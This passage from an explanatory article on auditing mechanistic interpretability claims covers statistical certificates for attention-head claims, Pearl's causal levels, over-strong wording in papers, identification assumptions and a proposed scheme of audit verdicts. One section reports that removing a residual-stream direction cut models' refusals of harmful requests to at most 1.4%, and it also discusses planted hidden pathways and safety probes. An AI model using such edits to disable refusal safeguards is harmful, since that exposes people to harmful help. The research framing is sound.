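Close to the threshold, $D^*$ is roughly $(\mu-\tau)^2 / \big(2\tau(1-\tau)\big)$. The number of trials needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the gap $\mu-\tau$, so halving the gap quadruples it. A team can save a lot of computing by setting a threshold that its claim should clear comfortably.

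He and colleagues simulated the usual practice of testing many sets of heads on one batch of prompts and reporting that one of them exceeds the threshold. When the best set was really half a point below the threshold, this produced a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their certificates produced no false claims in 3,600 simulated audits.

### The registered audits

He and colleagues then tested 223 claims on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, naming a country's capital, and a multiple-choice question about an object's colour. Each claim had the form "some set of at most $k$ heads succeeds more than $\tau$ of the time". The team searched for candidate sets of heads on 256 prompt pairs, then estimated their success rates in a pilot on up to 4,000 more. They registered the claims, the sets and the predicted number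 of trials before starting the live trials, each of which used a newly drawn pair.

The method certified 220 claims, using between 32 and 45,329 trials for each. For 89% of them, the number of trials fell within the range predicted in advance. The typical audit used about three times the theoretical minimum. The three failures all came from the smallest model at a threshold of 98%, where the best sets succeeded 98.04 to 98.10% of the time. Each failure used up 200,000 trials, as expected from the inverse-square law.

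The success rate of 220 out of 223 is weak evidence of how many published circuit claims are true, because the team registered a claim only if the pilot had already put it above the threshold. Many of the claims also overlap, since a claim about at most two heads implies the same claim about at most three. The 5% error level applies to each claim separately, not to the whole list. However, a separate validation sample of fresh prompts supports the list. Every certified set exceeded its threshold on that sample, and for 215 of them the lower end of a 99% interval did too.

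Showing that no smaller set would do takes far more trials. Ruling out every single head took up to 2,560 trials per model at the 90% threshold, and ruling out every pair took between 110,000 and 330,000. Where both parts of the test succeeded, the exact size of the smallest set was sometimes surprising. Three Qwen2.5 models named capitals almost perfectly, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three.

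The size, meaning the number of heads needed, depends on the threshold. Five GPT-2 models that differ only in seed answer IOI prompts about equally well (98.9 to 99.8%), and all need two heads at a threshold of 90%. At 95%, three models still need two heads, but the other two need three. In one model, the size at 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while the best pair's success rate only moved between 93.7 and 96.3%. Reporting the success rate along with the size prevents readers from mistaking a small shift in the rate for a new mechanism.

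### What a certificate covers

A certificate bounds the sampling error for one specified intervention, scoring method and source of prompts. The IOI audits drew new names and places for every trial but always used the same 12 templates, so they don't cover prompts built from other templates.

Changing the intervention can affect a result much more than sampling error does. When Asiaee swapped each internal unit of a shrunken image classifier with probability 0.1, one version agreed with the original network 99.0% of the time. At probability 0.5, agreement fell to 68.9%. The choice of score also matters. Asiaee certified that restoring three Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small recovers over 95% of the logit difference on average, but the smallest set that He and colleagues found in the same model contains no Name Movers. The two results are compatible because Asiaee measured how much of the logit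 difference returns, while He and colleagues measured how often the model switches to another sentence's answer.

A certificate doesn't show that the hook is correct. Suppose a hook meant for layer 8 writes to layer 9, and the answer switches in 95% of trials. Certifying "more than 90%" would then take at least about 180 trials in theory, and running more would only make the auditor more confident in a result from the wrong layer. He et al. therefore checked their code separately. Replacing no heads had to reproduce the ordinary run on the base prompt, and replacing every head had to reproduce the run on the donor prompt. Both matched to about 13 decimal places. For GPT-2 small, an independent implementation also agreed to within 0.000012.

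In one case, even a hook that did nothing would have passed their audit of refusals. The audit tested the claim that a model refuses fewer than 10% of harmful requests once some direction is removed from its residual stream. In five models that normally refuse 65 to 91% of such requests, removing the certified direction cut refusals to at most 1.4%. But SmolLM2-360M refused only 6.1% before any edit, so it already met the threshold. Its certificate, issued after 120 trials, is statistically valid, but He and colleagues note that little can be learned about that model from the result. Comparing each edited run with an unedited one would have ruled out this kind of pass.

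A certificate also doesn't show that the intervention produces natural activations. A swap that worked only through a hidden pathway like those Liu and Chen planted could succeed every time and be certified quickly. The refusal scoring has a similar gap. It is based on whether refusal phrases appear in the first 12 tokens of the reply, so a model that produced gibberish after the edit would also count as no longer refusing.

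## How published claims are worded and how an audit reports its verdicts

Each head-swapping certificate covered one exact claim that specified the heads, the threshold and the source of prompts. Most papers describe their results in ordinary sentences, and "this circuit performs the task" can mean much more than the experiment tested. An auditor has to decide what such a sentence claims before testing it. The auditor's own verdict needs to be worded just as carefully, because other people will quote it without describing the experiment.

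### Pearl's three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains these levels using a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
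|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | refusal can be decoded from this layer | whether the layer computes refusal |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing them change how often it refuses? | intervening here changes refusal on the tested prompts | whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| 3. Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model gave harmful help, which change would have made it refuse? | this change would have caused refusal in this run | whether the same holds for other prompts |

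Levels 1 and 2 give different answers when something else drives both the activation and the refusal. Suppose an early layer detects the word "bomb", which raises an activation $h$ and, by a separate route, makes refusal $y$ more likely. A high $h$ then predicts refusal, but forcing $h$ to be high changes nothing:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y), \qquad p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) = p(y).$$

Here $do$ marks a value that the experimenter sets instead of observing.

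Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In medicine this is an obstacle, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. But researchers can run a language model twice on the same prompt and change one activation in the second run. This directly answers many level 3 questions about a single prompt, as long as the researchers specify what they hold fixed (for example, whether backup heads are allowed to react to an ablation). A claim about "*the* circuit" is harder to test, because it implies that no other set of components could produce the same behaviour. Experiments on one set of components can't show that, however many prompts they cover.

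### A pilot study of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 to see how often wording goes beyond evidence. They gave each claim one level for its method and another for its wording. Probing counts as level 1, activation patching as level 2 and causal scrubbing as level 3. For wording, "predicts" is level 1, "mediates" is level 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are level 3. The gap is the wording level minus the method level, or zero if the wording level is lower.

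| Gap | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% | wording matches method |
| One level | 76 | 41.1% | a patching result presented as "the circuit" |
| Two levels | 23 | 12.4% | a probe's accuracy presented as "the model encodes" |

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap, with an interval from 44 to 63%. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the gaps. Gaps were more common in papers on circuit discovery (64%) than in applied papers (35%), which tend to describe how well a system performs rather than how the model works.

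A gap between a claim's wording and its methods doesn't make the claim false. One paper in the study's calibration set described its ablations and weight analysis as fully reverse-engineering an algorithm. That wording was one or two levels above its methods, but several groups had replicated the findings. The coding also ignores hedges, so "may encode" gets the same level as "encodes".

The sample and the coding both limit what readers can conclude from the 53.5%. Joshi and colleagues chose papers to cover the main methods, not at random, and they haven't published the list. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation under human oversight. In a fact-check of 43 claims from 12 papers, 84% of the claims needed no correction.

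When seven AI models coded all the claims from a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4 to 65.6%. Opus found 41.9% this way, almost 12 points below its earlier figure. All seven models agreed on the wording level of only about a third of the claims. The interval of 44 to 63% accounts for the choice of papers but not for the choice of annotator, which moved the result over a wider range.

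The word "encodes" is also classified inconsistently. The study's codebook puts it at level 3, so an author who trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" tense gets a gap of two levels between claim and evidence. Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts the word at level 1, which leaves no gap, so an author could follow the checklist and still be counted as overstating the evidence.

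The study therefore supports a rough estimate that between a third and two thirds of these claims are worded more strongly than their methods justify. An auditor can avoid arguing over verbs by stating in the claim what was measured. For example, "the model encodes tense at layer 8" becomes "a linear probe decodes tense from layer 8", and "this is the refusal circuit" becomes "ablating these five heads lowers the refusal rate on these prompts".

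### Identification assumptions

Even a claim at the right level depends on conditions that the experiment may not have tested. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, use the term "identification assumptions" for the conditions under which a measured effect supports the particular cause claimed. For instance, when a patch moves the logit difference as expected, the causal claim still depends on the patch not having opened a hidden pathway.

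| Method | What papers usually report | What they also have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | change in the logit difference | the patch acts only through the claimed pathway |
| SAE steering | change in behaviour | the SAE's features are the model's own units and not one of many possible sets |
| DAS | accuracy after swapping a variable | the search found a real alignment, not one that the fitting created |
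| Probing with ablation | effect of the ablation | the concept sits in one place, and the ablation removed all of it |

Lin and Liu use the term "validation metric substitution" for presenting the score in the middle column as if it established the assumption on the right. They audited ten papers from four areas of the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some in passing. Three analysed how sensitive their results were to an assumption, but none ran a test that could have falsified one. Five papers treated a validation score as causal support, three more did so with caveats, and two distinguished the score from causal support.

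These counts can't give a rate for the field, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. They picked the papers themselves, and a single person coded them. Both papers that kept validation and identification apart were written to expose failures of validation scores, so replacing them with two ordinary circuit papers could have reduced the count from two in ten to zero. Even a random sample of ten would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 26% of all papers had a section on identification assumptions, a random sample of ten would include no paper with such a section about 5% of the time, because $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$.

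Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again they found no dedicated section in any paper. But the coders saw only the title, abstract, area, venue and year, so they couldn't tell whether the full paper had such a section. Lin and Liu treat the absence of these sections as their most robust finding, although the design made that result almost certain. The number of papers that substituted a validation score was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders.

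### Two explanations of the same networks

Vague claims also make it hard to tell whether two papers disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that explained the same behaviour differently. The networks have a single hidden layer and, unlike language models, learn only to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. The network receives two shuffles, $x$ and $y$, and has to name the single shuffle $x \star y$ that has the same result as doing both.

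In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the networks represent shuffles as matrices and combine those. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that the networks instead use cosets, which are equal-sized families of related shuffles. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both had missed. The matrices rearrange a small fixed set of vectors that the network has learned. As a result, the network's score for a candidate answer $z$ depends approximately on

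$$x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1}$$

alone. This is the shuffle that changes nothing exactly when $z$ is the right answer.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested explanations with a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation gives a weak guarantee. Without an explanation, the program can either return 0%, a guarantee that holds for every network, or try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A good explanation should give a high guarantee with less computation. With the new explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than trying every pair. The team could get no useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

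For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof too loose. The method also works only on tiny networks, because it requires listing every possible input, which nobody can do for a language model. Still, it gave the rival explanations a common test, which neither original paper did.

Both earlier papers had passed peer review before the correction came. Lan and colleagues therefore propose continuous collaborative review on a shared platform. Researchers would post the replications, failed attempts and partial results that now get lost in forum comments and chat servers. In one such comment, a researcher reported that retesting the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. Users would debate auditing guidelines on public pages and link each claim to its evidence and assumptions. The platform would warn anyone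 following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false.

The platform has no users yet, and its success depends on people doing work that Lan and colleagues admit brings little prestige. They hope public portfolios of reviews will help. Linking claims to assumptions is useful even without the platform, because an audit report that lists the two separately lets a later reader see which verdicts to reopen.

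### What the audit report contains

The report has to let a stranger repeat the test and disagree with the verdict. It should include:

- the exact claim and its scope, copied from the claim register;
- the model's revision (an identifier for one exact version of its files), its number format, and the versions of the tokenizer and libraries;
- the site, the dose and the full list of prompts;
- the effect, with its interval and the unit of resampling;
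- the effect of every control, in the same units and the same table as the real effect;
- the size of every edit, real and null;
- exclusions, failed runs and the deviations log;
- the code and the raw outputs, with one row per prompt and intervention.

Software versions matter because an upgrade can change activations without raising an error, as the new default in TransformerLens does. The controls belong in the same table as the effect because a reader who sees only the effect will compare it with zero.

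Publishing raw outputs lets others apply a different measure. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The auditors reproduce the published patching effects on fresh seeds and prompts, so the code seems sound. But the original study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the logits of "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one. If the original team had published only average probabilities, the auditors would have had to rerun every experiment.

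Complete records also make automated checks possible. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes MechEvalAgent, an unfinished AI agent that reviews interpretability research partly by rerunning its experiments.

### Five verdicts

The field has no agreed procedure for auditing, according to Lan and colleagues, so an audit has to define its own verdicts. This is a proposed scheme:

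| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported within scope | The predicted effect appeared and exceeded every required control, with edits of comparable size. |
| Narrowed | The original claim failed, but a more limited one passed on data that played no part in choosing it. |
| Not established | The test was sound, but the effect, or its margin over the controls, was too small or too uncertain. |
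| Explained by an artefact | The auditors found a fault in the code, prompts, intervention or search and showed that it accounts for the result. |
| Not testable | The claim omits something essential, the model doesn't show the behaviour, or the auditors lack the access they need. |

The verdict "supported within scope" applies only to the model, prompts, site and dose listed in the register. Llama-3.2-1B, the model that passed the control in the false-hint study, does not qualify because it doesn't meet the condition on edit size. Eftekharizadeh treats passing the control as necessary but not sufficient, and also requires comparable edits and a contrast that isolates the claimed variable. The audit therefore reports the claim as "not established" and records the formal pass.

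Auditors can misuse the verdict "narrowed". When a claim about six languages fails, it will often still hold in one of them by chance. If the auditors choose that language from the test results, the narrower claim is a new hypothesis and needs new data.

The auditors need positive evidence to call a result an artefact. They can show that the suspected fault produces the effect by itself, or that the effect disappears when they remove the fault, as it did when Eftekharizadeh gave the misaligned prompts equal lengths. Even then, the verdict applies only to the evidence, because the mechanism may exist and a better experiment may find it.

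An audit gives each claim its own verdict, because a single grade for a paper would hide differences between its claims. In the invented heart attack audit, Lan and colleagues conclude that the central claim does not hold. With separate verdicts, the auditors could attribute the effects of some components to the choice of measure and still test a narrower claim about the components whose effects remained.

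### Why a failed control does not show that the mechanism is absent

When a null intervention has nearly the same effect as the real one, the output responds to the edit, but most of the response doesn't depend on the claimed variable. Noise may hide a smaller response that does. When the real intervention has no detectable effect, the auditors may have tested the wrong place. Eftekharizadeh lists several routes that the false-hint experiments could have missed, including a different set of directions, a nonlinear code, and a version of the hint that the model recodes for use in explanations.

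How much a failure tells us depends on how likely the test was to detect a real mechanism. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before the test, and that a false claim would pass 5% of the time. If the test detects a real mechanism with probability $s$, the chance that the claim is true after a failed test is

$$\frac{1-s}{(1-s) + 0.95}.$$

With $s = 0.95$, this is 5%, so the failure is strong evidence against the claim. With $s = 0.3$, it is still 42%, so the failure is very weak evidence against it. The auditors can estimate $s$ from planted mechanisms of similar strength. If they have no estimate, they can't say how much the failure counts against the claim.

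Some failed tests rule out the predicted effect. If a claim predicts that an ablation will lower accuracy by at least 20 points, and the interval for the drop runs from 0 to 3 points, the prediction is wrong for the tested model and prompts. The verdict is still "not established", but the report should add that the interval excludes the predicted effect.

After a verdict of "not established", people are also tempted to try again with a stronger edit or another method. Eftekharizadeh's rules forbid both once the test results are known, so a new attempt needs a new register entry and fresh data.

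### A record for the "keys" claim

The audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi produced a finding about what GPT-2 small does and a suggested explanation of why. The finding and the explanation need separate columns because the same evidence doesn't support both.

| Field | Behavioural finding | Mechanistic claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-2 small fails at IOI far more often when the object is "the keys" than with seven other objects | SAE feature 17,491, labelled "cryptographic keys", causes these failures |
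| Model and software | GPT-2 small in TransformerLens, Python 3.11, PyTorch 2.12; revision to be added | the same, with the layer 8 SAE from the release gpt2-small-res-jb |
| Prompts | 300 generated sentences from four templates, seed 42 | the 45 "keys" sentences |
| Site and dose | no intervention | input to layer 8, every token; the feature's whole contribution removed |
| Measure | the first word generated must be the right name | the same |
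| Effect | 42 of 45 failed, against 19 of 255: a difference of 86 points (74 to 91) | correct answers fell from 3 to 2 of 45; accuracy after ablation 4% (1 to 15%) |
| Controls | five seeds, with 75 to 93% of "keys" sentences failing in each | ranked first in one of five seeds; ablation of a matched feature still to be run |
| Edit size | none | to be measured in a rerun |
| Exclusions and deviations | no sentence excluded; finding made during analysis | explanation proposed after seeing the result |
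| Code and raw outputs | released | released |
| Verdict | supported within scope | not established |

Both intervals are calculated from the published counts, assuming the sentences are independent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi noticed the behavioural pattern in the sentences from seed 42, so the confirming evidence comes from the other four seeds. That evidence covers only eight objects, four templates and one strict scoring rule.

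The ablation rules out the version of the mechanistic claim in which the feature alone caused the failures at layer 8. If that version were true, removing the feature should have brought accuracy close to the 92.5% that the model reached on the other sentences, but the interval ends at 15%. Weaker versions remain possible, for example that several similar features cause the failures together.

The confound alone would not have settled the causal question. A feature that responds to the word "keys" could still be how the word causes failures, and only an intervention can test that. A third claim, that the feature signals failure at IOI in general, gets the verdict "explained by an artefact", since the feature barely activates on failures with other objects. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's method also favoured features like this one, because it averaged each feature's activation over the last three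 tokens, which include "keys" in a sentence that ends "gave the keys to".

### How strict the requirements should be

Researchers disagree about how much of this a paper should have to provide. Lin and Liu want conferences to require authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what kind of evidence identifies the cause. Authors would also list their assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible falsifier, and explain how the conclusions change if the assumption fails.

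Their best argument for stating assumptions is that it gives critics something definite to challenge. Economists now judge a causal claim by its stated assumptions, though they still disagree about causes. If the original IOI paper had stated the assumption that patching does not activate parallel circuits, reviewers could have asked for evidence in 2022, before Makelov and colleagues raised the problem.

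Authors may paste the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from boilerplate. Their rule also applies only to causal language, so authors can avoid it by describing their results as associations. That would often be an improvement, provided they keep to the weaker wording throughout the paper.

Only the scrambled-label null revealed the problem with Llama-3.2-3B in the false-hint study. Disclosure alone would not have revealed it. This is the best argument for requiring variable-specific controls, as Eftekharizadeh does. These controls measure how specific an effect is, so they can show when an author's sincere assumption of specificity is wrong.

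Strict controls can reject true claims, for example when a scrambled direction keeps some of the real signal. Lan and colleagues take seriously the concern that rigid standards will put researchers off. They propose keeping guidelines minimal, justifying each one with evidence and dropping those that turn out to be arbitrary. Eftekharizadeh's response is to measure and report whatever the null fails to match. That seems right for an audit, where a false pass can mislead people who rely on the verdict, but it would be a heavy burden for an exploratory paper that only claims to have found something worth testing.

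Others think practical usefulness is the right test. Nanda and others set out this pragmatic view in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, the view judges interpretability by results on tasks where success would bring researchers closer to a real goal. Results on random networks show that scores for internal structure can be high without being very informative. A probe that catches harmful requests other monitors miss is useful even if nobody can explain why it works.

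Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task does not guarantee success elsewhere. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and SAE probes that fail when the data change. Knowing which structure a method has found would help predict such failures. Lan and colleagues add that "it works" needs a definition too, because a benchmark may not represent how people will use the method. The pragmatist can answer that theoretical guarantees also rest on assumptions that may fail in use, and that testing on new kinds of data is a more direct check.

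The pragmatist is right about performance claims. "This probe catches 90% of harmful requests in last month's traffic, with 1% false alarms" needs support from fresh data and a good baseline, but not an explanation of the mechanism. The stricter requirements matter when someone uses an explanation to predict what a model will do in untested cases. An audit can register the performance claim and the explanation separately, so that a monitor may pass even if the explanation of how it works fails.
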